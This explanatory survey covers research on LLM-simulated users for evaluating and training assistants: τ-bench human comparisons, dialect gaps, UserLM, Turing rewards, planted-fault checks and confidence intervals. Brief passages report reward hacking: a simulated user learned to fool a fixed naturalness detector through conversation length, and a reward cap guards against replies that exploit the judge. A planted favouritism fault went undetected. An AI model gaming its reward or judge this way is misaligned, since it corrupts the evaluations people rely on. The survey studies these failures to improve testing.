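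Simulated users can also misjudge whether people would trust an answer. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to repeat an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. For college maths questions, people used confidently worded answers 90% of the time and hesitantly worded ones 15% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B used them 5% and 0% of the time, and Phi-3.5-mini 95% and 83%. In a second version of the test, the best model was still off by 22.5 points on average. These models are small and old, and the study didn't include any of the leading models of 2026.

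### When people and the database check disagree

The participants' verdicts bore little relation to τ-bench's verifiable reward. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures and in 67% of those it had marked as successes. They judged the other 33% of the marked successes unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Part of the disagreement may come from correct refusals. If the policy ruled out a request and the assistant explained this clearly, participants were supposed to answer "no" to the success question. The program gave a reward of 1 in 81% of those conversations, so some of the 33% may be cases where the assistant was right to refuse.

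Faulty tasks are another likely cause, since the study used the original version of τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that even a perfect assistant would fail about 24 of the benchmark's 165 tasks, or 15%. The assistant failed in 36% of the conversations with people, so wrong reference answers could account for up to two fifths of the failures. In the other cases, the participants may have been mistaken, because they didn't know what the database was supposed to contain at the end. Experts would have to review a sample of the conversations to find out how often the participants were right and how often the benchmark was.

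### Newer models in the user's role

The newest of the 31 models were from the generation of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. The assistant's success rate was 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, and 63.6% when people did.

The human figure is identical to the one from the earlier study, where the assistant was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the 20-point gap is due to a better assistant. This wouldn't affect the comparison between simulated users. With models specially trained to simulate users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure, so it was at least 8 points lower than with the three leading models.

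Newer models still reveal too much in their first message. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with real WildChat conversations of at most six turns. Real users revealed 56% of the details of their request in the first message. Models prompted to act as the user, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, revealed 70% to 77%. GPT-5.6 Sol also used more words to convey each detail, 83 compared with 34 for real users.

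### Four countries, two dialects and 18 tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, always with GPT-4o as the assistant. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with each of four models playing the customer. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched its simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 could have mistaken the 9-point rise for an improvement in its assistant.

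To choose 18 tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant did four of these tasks. American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were between 18 and 34.

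With the American participants, GPT-4o completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with the simulated user, it completed 39.0% with people. The simulated user therefore made the assistant look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

The fit also varied between groups of people. The last column gives the ECE in percentage points, over six levels of difficulty:

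| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the AAVE group of that age had only 22 members. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that the wording of their messages caused the difference.

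The differences in calibration error between the smaller groups are less certain. Each group had about 40 members, which gives roughly 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few conversations, chance would produce an error of about 7 points even if the simulated user matched people perfectly. The gap between 11.7 and 20.3 for the full American groups is stronger evidence.

### Do simulated users make a test easier?

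The two studies agree about the average. By design, the 18 tasks had a success rate of 50% with the simulated user, compared with 45.2% with the American participants. The simulated user made the tasks slightly easier overall, although it made some harder.

The simulated user's apparent harshness on the hardest tasks comes partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks. If GPT-4o can complete a task 20% of the time, it will still fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, so a set of tasks with no successes is likely to include some that it failed by chance. Running them again with the same simulated user would probably produce a few successes and shrink the 30.8-point gap. For the same reason, tasks with five successes look easier than they are. Selection less easily explains the drop from 60% to 39% on moderately difficult tasks, but that result comes from only three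 tasks.

People may lower the average because they cause a larger share of the failures than simulated users do. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the assistant and 40.0% to the user. With people, they attributed 24.5% to the assistant and 62.2% to the user, who had, for example, misunderstood the instruction or followed only part of it.

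Some of these mistakes would be rare outside a study. Participants had to pretend to want what their instructions said, which could be complicated. In one task, the customer wants to split a payment between two cards and has three fallback plans if that isn't possible. A real customer would know their own wishes better than a participant who has just read about someone else's. The success rates with people may therefore be too low, and simulated users may be less lenient than they appear. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 check how well participants had played their roles and removing conversations that failed. But this could also remove the careless or confused customers that an assistant has to deal with in practice.

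### Asking a model to behave more like a person

The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested this prompt on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite expressions | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
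| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with emotional expressions | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Expected calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do, and showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. Its index fell by more than 6 points. Telling a model about a habit doesn't ensure that it will show the habit as often as people do, though a test of one prompt on one model doesn't rule out that prompting can work.

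When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, as the simulated user, to use polite expressions only once or twice in a conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulated user a name and city from India, Nigeria or Kenya, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. The politeness instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. Each task was run only five times, so many of them might have moved even with the same prompt, and these results don't establish which groups each instruction helps.

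### Learning from real users' messages

Developers train assistants to give complete, polite and well-organised answers, and a model keeps these habits when prompted to act as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of conversations. They report that better assistants make worse simulated users. When UserLM played the user in conversations about coding and maths, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

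A lower score for the assistant doesn't necessarily mean the simulated user is more realistic, because an assistant can also fail if the user never tells it what the task is. This seems to be a problem with UserLM. Gul and colleagues found that its 8-billion-parameter version conveyed only 64% of the details it was supposed to, compared with 96% in real conversations. On τ-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its User-Sim Index was 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. Zhou and colleagues found that assistants succeeded less often with all four specially trained user models than with people, which they attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

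Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to fix this. They first trained a model on users' messages from WildChat, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task, ending the conversation at the right time and sounding natural. A second, smaller model scored naturalness by classifying conversations as simulated or real. The researchers retrained this detector every 25 steps, because the simulated user soon learned to get past a fixed detector by producing conversations of a particular length.

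They count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the details, ends properly, has no basic faults such as copied instructions, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors:

| User | Details conveyed | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before the rewards | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
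| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is the best of these simulated users, but more than half of its conversations were invalid by this standard. For requests with seven details, only 13% of its conversations were valid.

The rewards mainly improved how well UserLM-2.0 stuck to the task. In their strictest test, Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector for each simulated user. These detectors gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before the rewards, so the conversations had become easier to detect with a detector trained for that simulator. UserLM-2.0 looks slightly more natural in the table because a conversation there needs to pass only one of three detectors.

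Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user called MIMESIS partly on 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the answers, information that ordinary conversation records lack. Gemini had to guess these thoughts for the latent evaluation states described earlier. GPT-5.6 then searched the conversations for behaviour that makes an assistant's job harder. The most common kind, with 41% of the instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user hadn't mentioned, as when a user silently objects to a lesson at the end of an essay.

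### Rewarding messages that pass as human

A person could react to the same answer in many ways, so a simulated user doesn't have to reproduce the exact message the real user sent. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a judge can't tell that a model wrote its message. Turing rewards are named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person.

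The judge, a large Qwen model, reads a user's earlier messages and the current conversation, then two possible replies, one from the user and one from the simulated user. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4 means the judge can't decide, and earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 0.67 because a reply that seems much more human than the real one has probably exploited a weakness in the judge.

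They then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from each pair. The table shows how often people picked the simulated reply instead. All three simulated users started from the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded for passing as human | 57% | 50% |

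If people can't tell the replies apart, they should pick the simulated one half the time. In chatbot conversations, the model trained only on real messages had already reached 50%. The Turing reward raised this to 57%, so people found the simulated user more convincing than the real one. This is a small sign of the exaggeration the limit was meant to prevent. On Reddit, the Turing reward worked no better than rewarding similarity.

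People may not be the best judges of which reply is real. In most of the comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply more often than people did. The test also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a simulated user reveals its preferences at a natural pace over a whole conversation.

Gul and colleagues had much less success with rewards from an LLM judge. Without any reward for naturalness, 42.0% of their simulated user's conversations passed as human. That share fell to 14.0% when the judge scored naturalness on a five-point scale, and to 24.5% when it compared simulated conversations with real ones. The two studies may disagree because Gul and colleagues measure success with trained detectors, which can pick up regularities across a whole conversation that a person comparing two replies would miss. Neither study tested the other's simulated user.

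### Do more realistic users produce better assistants?

An assistant trained with unrealistic simulated users may not do well with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users while keeping the judges and training method the same.

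All the simulated users used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One had a prompt to act as a user, one began with a real user's opening message, and one had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. For the last simulated user, the researchers trained the model on real users' messages from WildChat, much as in UserLM.

In the study's main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better answer. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench:

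| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Preferred to the untrained assistant by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Prompt only | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 56.6% | not tested |
| Persona | 57.7% | not tested |
| Trained on real messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

In this experiment, training with the more realistic simulated user produced a better assistant. Training with the prompted user made no detectable difference to real people, but training with the more realistic one did. People also preferred the resulting assistant to the one trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time.

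WildBench probably exaggerates the advantage, because its tasks come from WildChat, which also supplied the messages that the best simulated user was trained on. The study with people avoids this problem but covers only writing tasks, and on WildBench the gains over the prompted user were largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding. The researchers also trained only one assistant with each simulated user, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

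Using a larger model to simulate the user helped only if the model had been trained on real users' messages. For simulators prompted with a persona, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the share of WildBench requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, which isn't a significant gain. For simulators trained on real messages, the same increase in size raised the share from 61.5% to 64.8%.

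The assistants also differed clearly only when the realistic user tested them. In tests with the prompted user, the assistant trained with the prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the realistic user scored 88.7. In tests with the realistic user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who used the prompted user for both training and testing would have concluded that the two assistants were about equally good.

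Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage for assistants trained with MIMESIS. These assistants scored 29.5 on average with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But Phan and colleagues didn't test the assistants with people, so Suh and colleagues' evidence is stronger.

A simulated user that works well for training may still be unsuitable for testing. When Gul and colleagues compared simulated users, the realistic one from Suh and colleagues' experiment conveyed only 61% of the details of a request, and 14.1% of its conversations were valid. In training, judges scored how well the assistant handled each conversation, so the assistant could still learn from a user that left out details. On a benchmark like τ-bench, the assistant would fail any task in which the user left out a required change.

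## How to check a simulated-user evaluation

One assistant may score higher than another because the simulated user treated them differently. For example, it may have told one assistant more, or accepted a draft from one that it would have rejected from the other. Testers therefore need to check the simulated user before they use its conversations to score assistants.

### Why testers can't just replay real messages

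Evaluators can avoid unrealistic messages by sending the new assistant what a real user once sent to an older one. But like the scripted follow-ups in MT-Bench, these messages may not fit what the new assistant says. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes this problem for assistants that answer customers on behalf of a business. A recorded "yes" or "that one" can make no sense if the new assistant has asked a different question.

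Luo and Gao, who work at Meta, therefore have a language model adapt the recorded conversation. Their system first extracts everything the customer asked for and every answer they gave. The simulated user then follows five rules:

1. It answers a question only if the extracted information contains the answer.
2. It raises the customer's remaining requests one at a time.
3. It keeps the customer's tone and wording where they still fit.
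4. Where a message no longer fits, it rewords it as little as possible.
5. It ends the conversation once it has raised every request.

Most importantly, the simulated user must make all of the original requests and no new ones. If it changes the task, a good assistant could look worse than its predecessor.

Before using the simulated user, testers check whether it keeps to the customer's requests, behaves like that customer, and writes understandable messages, and whether repeated runs with an unchanged assistant produce stable scores. They also ask people whether they prefer the simulated conversation or the replay. They use the answers only to check how natural the simulated conversation sounds, because a natural conversation can still omit a request.

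Luo and Gao don't report how well their simulated user did on these checks. Their agreement figures are for the judges that score real conversations.

### The agreement that the judges reached

The judges look for two kinds of failure: the assistant could have helped but didn't, or the business never supplied the necessary information. Luo and Gao compare the verdicts with auditors' labels, using the net detection rate:

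$$\text{NDR} = \text{share of failures flagged} - \text{share of other conversations flagged}$$

A judge that flags 70% of the failures and 15% of the other conversations has an NDR of 0.55. A perfect judge has an NDR of 1, and one that guesses has an NDR of 0.

| | Assistant's failures | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Judges, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
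| Human comparison, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The first audit found that the judges were no better than chance at detecting the assistant's failures, although they had been in use for over a year and checks on their individual components had looked acceptable. Testers therefore need to check the final score as well as the parts that go into it.

The judges improved while the company was also revising its guidelines and training its human reviewers, so the study can't show what caused the improvement. It worked best to have a judge and a person label each conversation independently and a second reviewer settle any disagreement. For one assistant, this process was right about task completion 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone.

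### A good and a deliberately bad recommender

Another check is whether a simulated user reacts to a bad assistant the way people do. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this test, collected at Google. In 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which subtly misread requests, added irrelevant fun facts and used a degraded search.

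After each conversation, participants reviewed it and marked how they had felt at each turn. They reported being satisfied 38% of the time and frustrated 6% of the time with the good recommender, compared with 23% and 16% with the bad one.

The researchers also used these first-person labels to test outsiders' estimates of satisfaction. An LLM judge's ratings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.165 with participants' own ratings, and ratings by people who read the conversations did no better (0.155). But the judge and these readers agreed much more closely with each other (0.579). A tester who validated the judge only against outside readers would have overestimated how accurately it estimated users' satisfaction.

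In the main test, called counterfactual validation, the researchers built simulated users only from conversations with the good recommender. They then had these simulated users talk to the bad recommender and compared their behaviour with that of people who had used it. Similarly, testers usually need to predict how people will react to an assistant they haven't used yet.

The researchers compared three simulated users based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received three similar real conversations as examples before each message, and the third was Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra training on real conversations.

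They measured the difference from people with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of people but only 20% of simulated users have finished by the third turn, and the gap is never larger, the statistic is 0.40. Identical distributions give 0. These are the results with the bad recommender:

| Behaviour | Prompt only | With examples | Trained | Two groups of people |
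|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The last column compares two random groups of people who used the good recommender, so it gives only a rough idea of the variation to expect by chance.

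In a blog post about the study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompted user as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad recommender, even though its prompt included instructions that its mood should worsen if it made no progress and that it could leave at any time. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people did.

These distances don't directly measure whether a simulated user changed its behaviour. A simulated user that acted the same with both recommenders could still score well on any habit that people hardly changed. A better measure would compare the size of the change in simulated users and participants, for example by checking whether frustration rises by about 10 percentage points in both.

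On eight of eleven behaviours, the simulated user trained only on conversations with the good recommender acted more like people using the bad recommender than the version trained on conversations with both did. Training on conversations with the bad recommender should have helped, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

None of the three simulated users could pass as human. A detector trained on real and simulated conversations gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being real. But when the only simulated conversations in its training data came from the prompted user, the detector gave the trained user's conversations an average of 0.963. A high score for human-likeness may therefore mean only that the detector wasn't trained on conversations from that simulator.

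### Scoring the simulated user with another model

*ToolTurns* used a separate judge, GPT-4o mini, to score the simulated user on seven qualities, such as realism, clarity and awareness of what the assistant had said. For comparison, the judge also scored dialogues written by people. The simulated user averaged 0.851 out of 1, while the human-written dialogues averaged 0.772, even with single-line items excluded. On realism alone, the simulated user scored 0.766 and the human-written dialogues 0.610.

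The two sets of conversations involved different assistants and tools, and the simulated ones were longer, which tended to raise the judge's scores. Still, a judge that rates simulated users as more realistic than human-written ones can't be used to show that a simulator resembles people.

The judge also failed to penalise vagueness. As the simulated user, GPT-4o mini mentioned about half as many specific names and other details per message as Qwen3-32B, but their overall scores were almost the same (0.858 and 0.862). A user who mentions nothing specific has fewer chances to make a mistake.

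The score also responded little to real improvements. The researchers had a model check 1,272 of Qwen's messages and rewrite the faulty ones, and it changed 42% of the messages it checked. A program then found 41% fewer defects in the rewritten messages, and human annotators who didn't know which version was new preferred it in 76 of 120 cases. But when the checker had flagged a message as too long, annotators preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases. In a full comparison, the judge's overall score rose only from 0.862 without this step to 0.871 with it.

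A simulated user that sounds more human can give less accurate results. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared simulated customers with 483 of the τ-bench conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected from people. The assistant had succeeded in 61% of these. With plain GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the assistant's success rate was within 9 points of that. When the simulated customer used personas from a method designed to make users realistic, a judge found it much harder to distinguish from a person, but the assistant's success rate was off by 22 points. The study used only one assistant, so it doesn't show which simulated user would rank several assistants most accurately.

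### Planting faults on purpose

Testers can also deliberately introduce faults into a simulated user and see whether their checks detect them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing sets of checks on ten faults, such as giving the user the wrong goal, making it accept broken work, or telling it to favour one assistant.

The checks adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four sets of checks detected favouritism, although it changed the assistants' scores and ranks. One set nearly always gave higher scores to groups of users who accepted broken work than to normal groups.

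Two faults can also cancel out. The normal simulated user wrote more messages than real users did, so its conversations became more realistic in length when the researchers cut them short. The researchers' own statistics on groups of users therefore did not detect the shortening, but a check of whether each user had kept to their requirements did.

Their full set of checks detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they designed the set to address gaps they had already found. They also counted a fault as detected if just one score fell reliably on average. When they removed the user's requirements, for example, the most sensitive score fell in only about 60% of cases, so it would often miss the fault in a single conversation. They detected favouritism only by comparing the assistants' ranking with a trusted ranking, which testers often don't have.

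### A plan for comparing two assistants

Suppose a company wants to know which of two writing assistants, A and B, more often produces a text that meets all of a user's hidden preferences. It writes 200 tasks like the personal essay, each with three preferences. A program checks the length, and a judge from another model family checks the rest.

The tester first runs about 20 tasks and reads the conversations for leakage and forgotten preferences. They also try a deliberately bad assistant that ignores every complaint. If the simulated user expresses as much satisfaction with this assistant as with A, the simulated user isn't ready.

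In the main test, each assistant has four conversations per task, or 1,600 in total. At the 2 to 17 cents per conversation reported for *SimulatorArena*, these would cost $32 to $272.

The tester then calculates $d_i$ for each task, which is A's success rate over four runs minus B's. The estimated difference $\bar d$ is the average of these values. With $s_d$ for their standard deviation and $n$ tasks, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

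$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two assistants task by task. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so this gives a less noisy estimate of the difference between them than comparing two separate averages.

To choose the number of tasks, the tester needs a guess at $s_d$. With $K$ runs per task,

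$$s_d^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference between the assistants varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the random variation between runs of the same task. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 1/6. If the two assistants' chances also have a correlation of 0.5, $\omega^2$ is 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9 for this example, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12.)

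With four runs, $s_d^2$ is then $1/12 + (1/6+1/6)/4 = 1/6$, so the standard error for 200 tasks is $\sqrt{(1/6)/200} = 0.029$, or 2.9 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how large a true difference must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total conversations | 95% interval | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
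| 200 | 1 | 400 | ±8.9 points | 12.8 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1,600 | ±5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | ±4.7 points | 6.8 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1,600 | ±4.5 points | 6.4 points |

For the same number of conversations, new tasks are more useful than repeated runs. Repeats are still worthwhile when good tasks take a lot of work to write.

The tester can also compare A with itself, using a second set of 800 conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. By the same calculation, the two sets should differ by more than 4 points only about one time in twenty. A larger gap would suggest that something changed between runs, such as the version of the model playing the user.

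### What a small human sample can do

The company then has 80 people hold one conversation each, so that 40 of the tasks are done once with each assistant. At 5 to 7 dollars per conversation, this would cost 400 to 560 dollars.

Under the same assumptions, a test with people would give an interval of about ±20 points for the difference between A and B, far too wide to confirm a small lead. Narrowing it to the simulated test's ±5.7 points would take about 500 tasks and 1,000 human conversations, and would cost 5,000 to 7,000 dollars.

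The small sample is still useful for checking the simulated user. It can show whether people reveal much less in their first message than the simulated user does, or object to different things. It also estimates the overall success rate to within roughly 11 points, which is enough to notice if the assistants do 20 points better with simulated users than with people.

### When the result is too close to call

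Suppose A succeeds in 54% of its conversations and B in 49%, and $s_d$ turns out as planned. The difference is 5 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7 and includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that A is better. If A led by 10 points, the interval would run from 4.3 to 15.7, and the company could conclude that A does better with this simulated user.

A common mistake is to treat every conversation as independent, which would make the 5-point lead look more certain than it is. With all 1,600 conversations counted as independent, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the interval would run from 0.1 to 9.9, which just excludes zero. But four conversations about the same essay provide less information than four conversations about different tasks. The same problem arises if several tasks are variations on one scenario. In one of Miller's real examples, accounting for related questions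 tripled the standard error.

The company would need about 520 tasks, with four runs per task, to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. It could instead treat the assistants as tied and choose the cheaper one. Guessing from the simulated scores is risky with such a small lead, since Bodhwani and colleagues found that a judge preferred the less successful assistant in 31% of pairs that were less than 10 points apart.

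The interval also doesn't cover errors by the judge. Suppose A and B each succeed half the time, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly passes 20% of A's failures and 10% of B's. A then appears to succeed 60% of the time and B 55%. With 800 tasks and four runs each, the interval for this false 5-point lead would run from 2.2 to 7.8 points, and a bigger test would only narrow it around the false lead.

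*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for a judge's errors using a sample of human labels and include the remaining uncertainty in the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that the judge makes the same errors with every assistant. Checking whether its error rates differ between assistants takes many labels. With 50 labelled failures from each assistant, the estimated gap between the 20% and 10% error rates would have a confidence interval of about ±14 points.

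The interval doesn't account for the choice of simulated user either. If the lead matters, the company should repeat the test with a second simulated user and a second judge, and have both judges score the conversations from both simulated users.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to find the following in a report of such a test:

- the models and versions used as assistants, simulated user and judge, with their prompts
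- the disclosure and stopping rules, and how often the simulated user broke them
- what counts as success, and whether a program, a judge or the simulated user decides
- the number of tasks, groups of related tasks and runs per task, and any conversations left out
- the difference between the assistants with its interval, and which sources of chance the interval covers
- the judge's error rates for each assistant, with the number of human labels behind them, and whether the scores include a correction
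- how the simulated user reacted to a deliberately bad assistant
- who took part in the human sample, and how their conversations differed from the simulated ones
- whether the result held with another simulated user and another judge
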